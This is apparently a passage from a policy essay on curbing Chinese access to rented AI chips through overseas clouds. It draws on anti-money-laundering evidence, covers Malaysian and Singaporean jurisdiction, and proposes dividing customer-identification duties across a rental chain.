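*Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that black-market prices had reached $2.8 million before the rule. The later figure may reflect stronger demand from companies that can no longer rent, though the two prices may be for different equipment.

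A ban can still reduce Chinese access to chips. Some companies won't break the law, and a large developer may not trust an obscure front company with its model weights. A cluster as large as ByteDance's planned 36,000-chip one would also be very hard to rent under a false name. But the government would learn less about who uses the chips from a ban than from a license it sometimes grants.

### What anti-money-laundering rules have achieved

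Banks have been legally required to identify their customers for much longer than cloud companies have discussed a similar duty, and the results are a reason not to expect too much from one.

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities worldwide seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money that passed through the financial system, probably about 0.2%. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that EU countries ultimately confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits.

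The share is fairly certain to be small, since it would still be only a few percent if the estimate of criminal income were five times too high. The exact percentages are unreliable because nobody can count criminal income directly. They are also a poor measure of deterrence, because if a bank's questions stop a criminal from opening an account, there is nothing to seize. Researchers don't have a good estimate of how much crime the rules prevent, which is the most important missing number.

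**Compliance costs.** Financial firms spent an estimated $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide, according to a LexisNexis Risk Solutions study that Egan and Heim cite. These totals are rough because they come from a survey, and LexisNexis sells compliance services. FinCEN, the US agency that receives the firms' reports, got $229 million in the government's 2024 budget, so firms spent roughly $180 in the United States for every dollar FinCEN received. Police and prosecutors also spend money on this, but private firms clearly bear most of the cost.

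US regulators barely enforced the bank reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reports rose sharply, and customers tried harder to avoid being reported. Given the timing, the penalty probably contributed to the rise, but this is one episode, and a money laundering law that Congress passed the following year may also have contributed. This history suggests that companies largely ignore an identification duty that nobody enforces.

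**Over-reporting.** *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2007) shows how penalties can also be too high. In its model, a bank sees how suspicious each transaction looks and decides whether to report it. The government has limited time, so it uses the reports to choose what to investigate, and it fines the bank for any laundering the bank failed to report. As the fine rises, the bank protects itself by reporting transactions that look less and less suspicious. If it reports everything, the government learns nothing about which ones to investigate.

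The cloud provider with 10,000 tenants, 20 of them hiding the real user, illustrates this. Suppose a report costs the provider $1,000 and the authorities eventually discover every hidden user. If the penalty for failing to report one is $50,000, the provider saves money by reporting any tenant with more than a 2% chance of hiding a user. It would report the 216 tenants that failed the first check, about 7% of whom are hiding a user, but not the others, whose chance is only 0.04%. If the penalty is $5 million, the cutoff falls to 0.02% and the provider reports all 10,000.

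Takáts suggested lower fines and a fee for each report. The mathematics is sound, but its relevance depends on whether real compliance staff behave like the bank in the model. In the US during that period, reports rose and money laundering prosecutions fell, which fits the theory, though prosecutors may also have had other priorities after the September 11 attacks.

A bank can avoid the cost of checking a risky customer by closing the account. In a 2018 report, the US Government Accountability Office estimated that about 80% of banks near the Mexican border had limited or refused accounts for types of customers they considered high-risk. The estimate comes from a survey of the banks, so it is good evidence of what they did and why.

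There is also evidence of harm to honest companies. *Broken Relationships*, by Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, used company data from emerging European economies and found that when local banks lost their correspondent accounts, their business customers exported less, and those customers' total sales and employment fell. This is the strongest causal evidence here because the study compared affected and unaffected companies, although losing all dollar payments is probably worse than losing one cloud provider.

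Chip sellers that refuse any neocloud with Chinese customers are behaving like those banks. Checking whether each Chinese customer is allowed would take time, and chips are scarce enough that the sellers can find other buyers. CFi.CN reports that data center loans are only a low single-digit percentage of the Singaporean banks' lending, so the banks could drop small neoclouds without much loss. A government that increases penalties should expect more of these blanket refusals, and could reduce them by stating clearly which checks are enough.

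### Jurisdiction and host states

US export rules can apply to a chip made in Taiwan and installed in Malaysia because US technology went into making it. The threat of withholding new chips also gives the United States more influence over foreign operators than it would have over foreign web hosts, which can buy ordinary servers from many suppliers. That influence is weaker over operators that don't plan to expand or that use Chinese chips.

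US officials also can't enter a Malaysian data center or demand a Malaysian reseller's files without Malaysia's help. Heim and Egan warned that if the United States acted alone, customers might move to less regulated countries and global cloud companies might shift their business to foreign entities. Other governments may resent the reach of US law even when they share its aims. Allison and Triolo cite the backlash in France against the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law on access to data held abroad, and the reluctance of Japan and the Netherlands to copy US controls on chipmaking equipment. China has threatened countermeasures against the November rule.

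Malaysia has a great deal at stake because it attracted RM123.5 billion, roughly $30 billion, of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). In July 2025 its government began requiring a permit and at least 30 days' notice to export, transship or carry through the country any high-performance AI chip of US origin. That rule helps catch smuggling, but it doesn't cover rentals, because renting a chip doesn't move it across the border. Malaysia has also licensed cloud providers since 2022, but under a light system that registers providers without requiring them to identify their customers' customers.

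Singapore controls exports of listed strategic goods and prosecutes people who lie to suppliers about them. In 2024 it amended its Cybersecurity Act to give major cloud and data center companies security duties, but these cover attacks and outages, not users' identities. Its most direct pressure on rental chains now comes through finance. CFi.CN reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises the banks, has told them to stay alert and assess the risks carefully.

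Both countries could do more than the United States can from a distance. Malaysia could make user identification a condition of its existing cloud license and send inspectors to compare the records with the machines. It might not want to drive away Chinese customers for Washington's sake, but it could require operators to identify their users without banning any of them. It would then have something to offer US officials in exchange for easier access to chips.

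### One duty or several in the running example

Suppose the data center in the running example is in Malaysia and the unnamed developer is Chinese. If the law gives the whole duty to the cloud firm, the firm is clearly responsible for a missing name. A direct check on the developer might cost the firm $10,000.

But the consultancy has promised the developer secrecy, and the law wouldn't require it to cooperate. A single duty also fails completely if the cloud firm is the dishonest party.

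Giving every party the same duty could result in fewer end users being properly checked than giving it to one party. Suppose a party with sole responsibility checks properly 80% of the time. If three parties share the duty and each still checks 80% of the time, at least one will check in 99% of rental chains. But if each relies on the others and checks only 40% of the time, that falls to 78%, slightly lower than with one party and at greater total cost. These numbers are invented and assume that the parties decide independently, but auditors and banks have often relied on checks that another firm had not made.

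A better arrangement gives the cloud firm the main duty and each of the others a different, smaller one.

| Party | Duty | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Tell the cloud firm whom it acts for before anyone logs in | The servers, and prosecution of the director who signs |
| Reseller | Accept only customers who agree to this, and report changes | Its deposit and its account |
| Cloud firm | Verify the developer, review logins and suspend access if answers are missing | Fines and its supply of chips |
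| Server maker | Hold back new orders until the cloud firm accounts for its large users | Civil penalties |
| Landlord | Confirm the tenant and the number of servers | A modest fine |
| Government | Add up large rentals across operators and decide on licenses | – |

A legal duty on the consultancy would normally override confidentiality clauses, which a contract with the reseller can't easily do. The developer would have to let the consultancy name it or do without the servers. Once the cloud firm had the name, it would see that 512 Blackwell chips are above the threshold and apply for a license. If the consultancy lied, the director who signed the false answer should be punished, but the cloud firm should not be, as long as it had checked the answer against payments and logins.

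The division would be hard to enforce across borders. If the consultancy is British, Malaysia can't easily prosecute its director, and British authorities may give low priority to a breach of Malaysian licensing rules. The cloud firm could reduce the problem by taking the declaration under English law, as its lease might already allow, and by keeping control of the servers until it has verified the declaration.

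Of the parties in the table, only the reseller and the cloud firm would deal with a thief who wants one server. The server maker looks at large users, the government adds up large rentals, and there may be no consultancy. The reseller and the cloud firm would therefore need to identify small customers as well, at a cost closer to $39 than $10,000.
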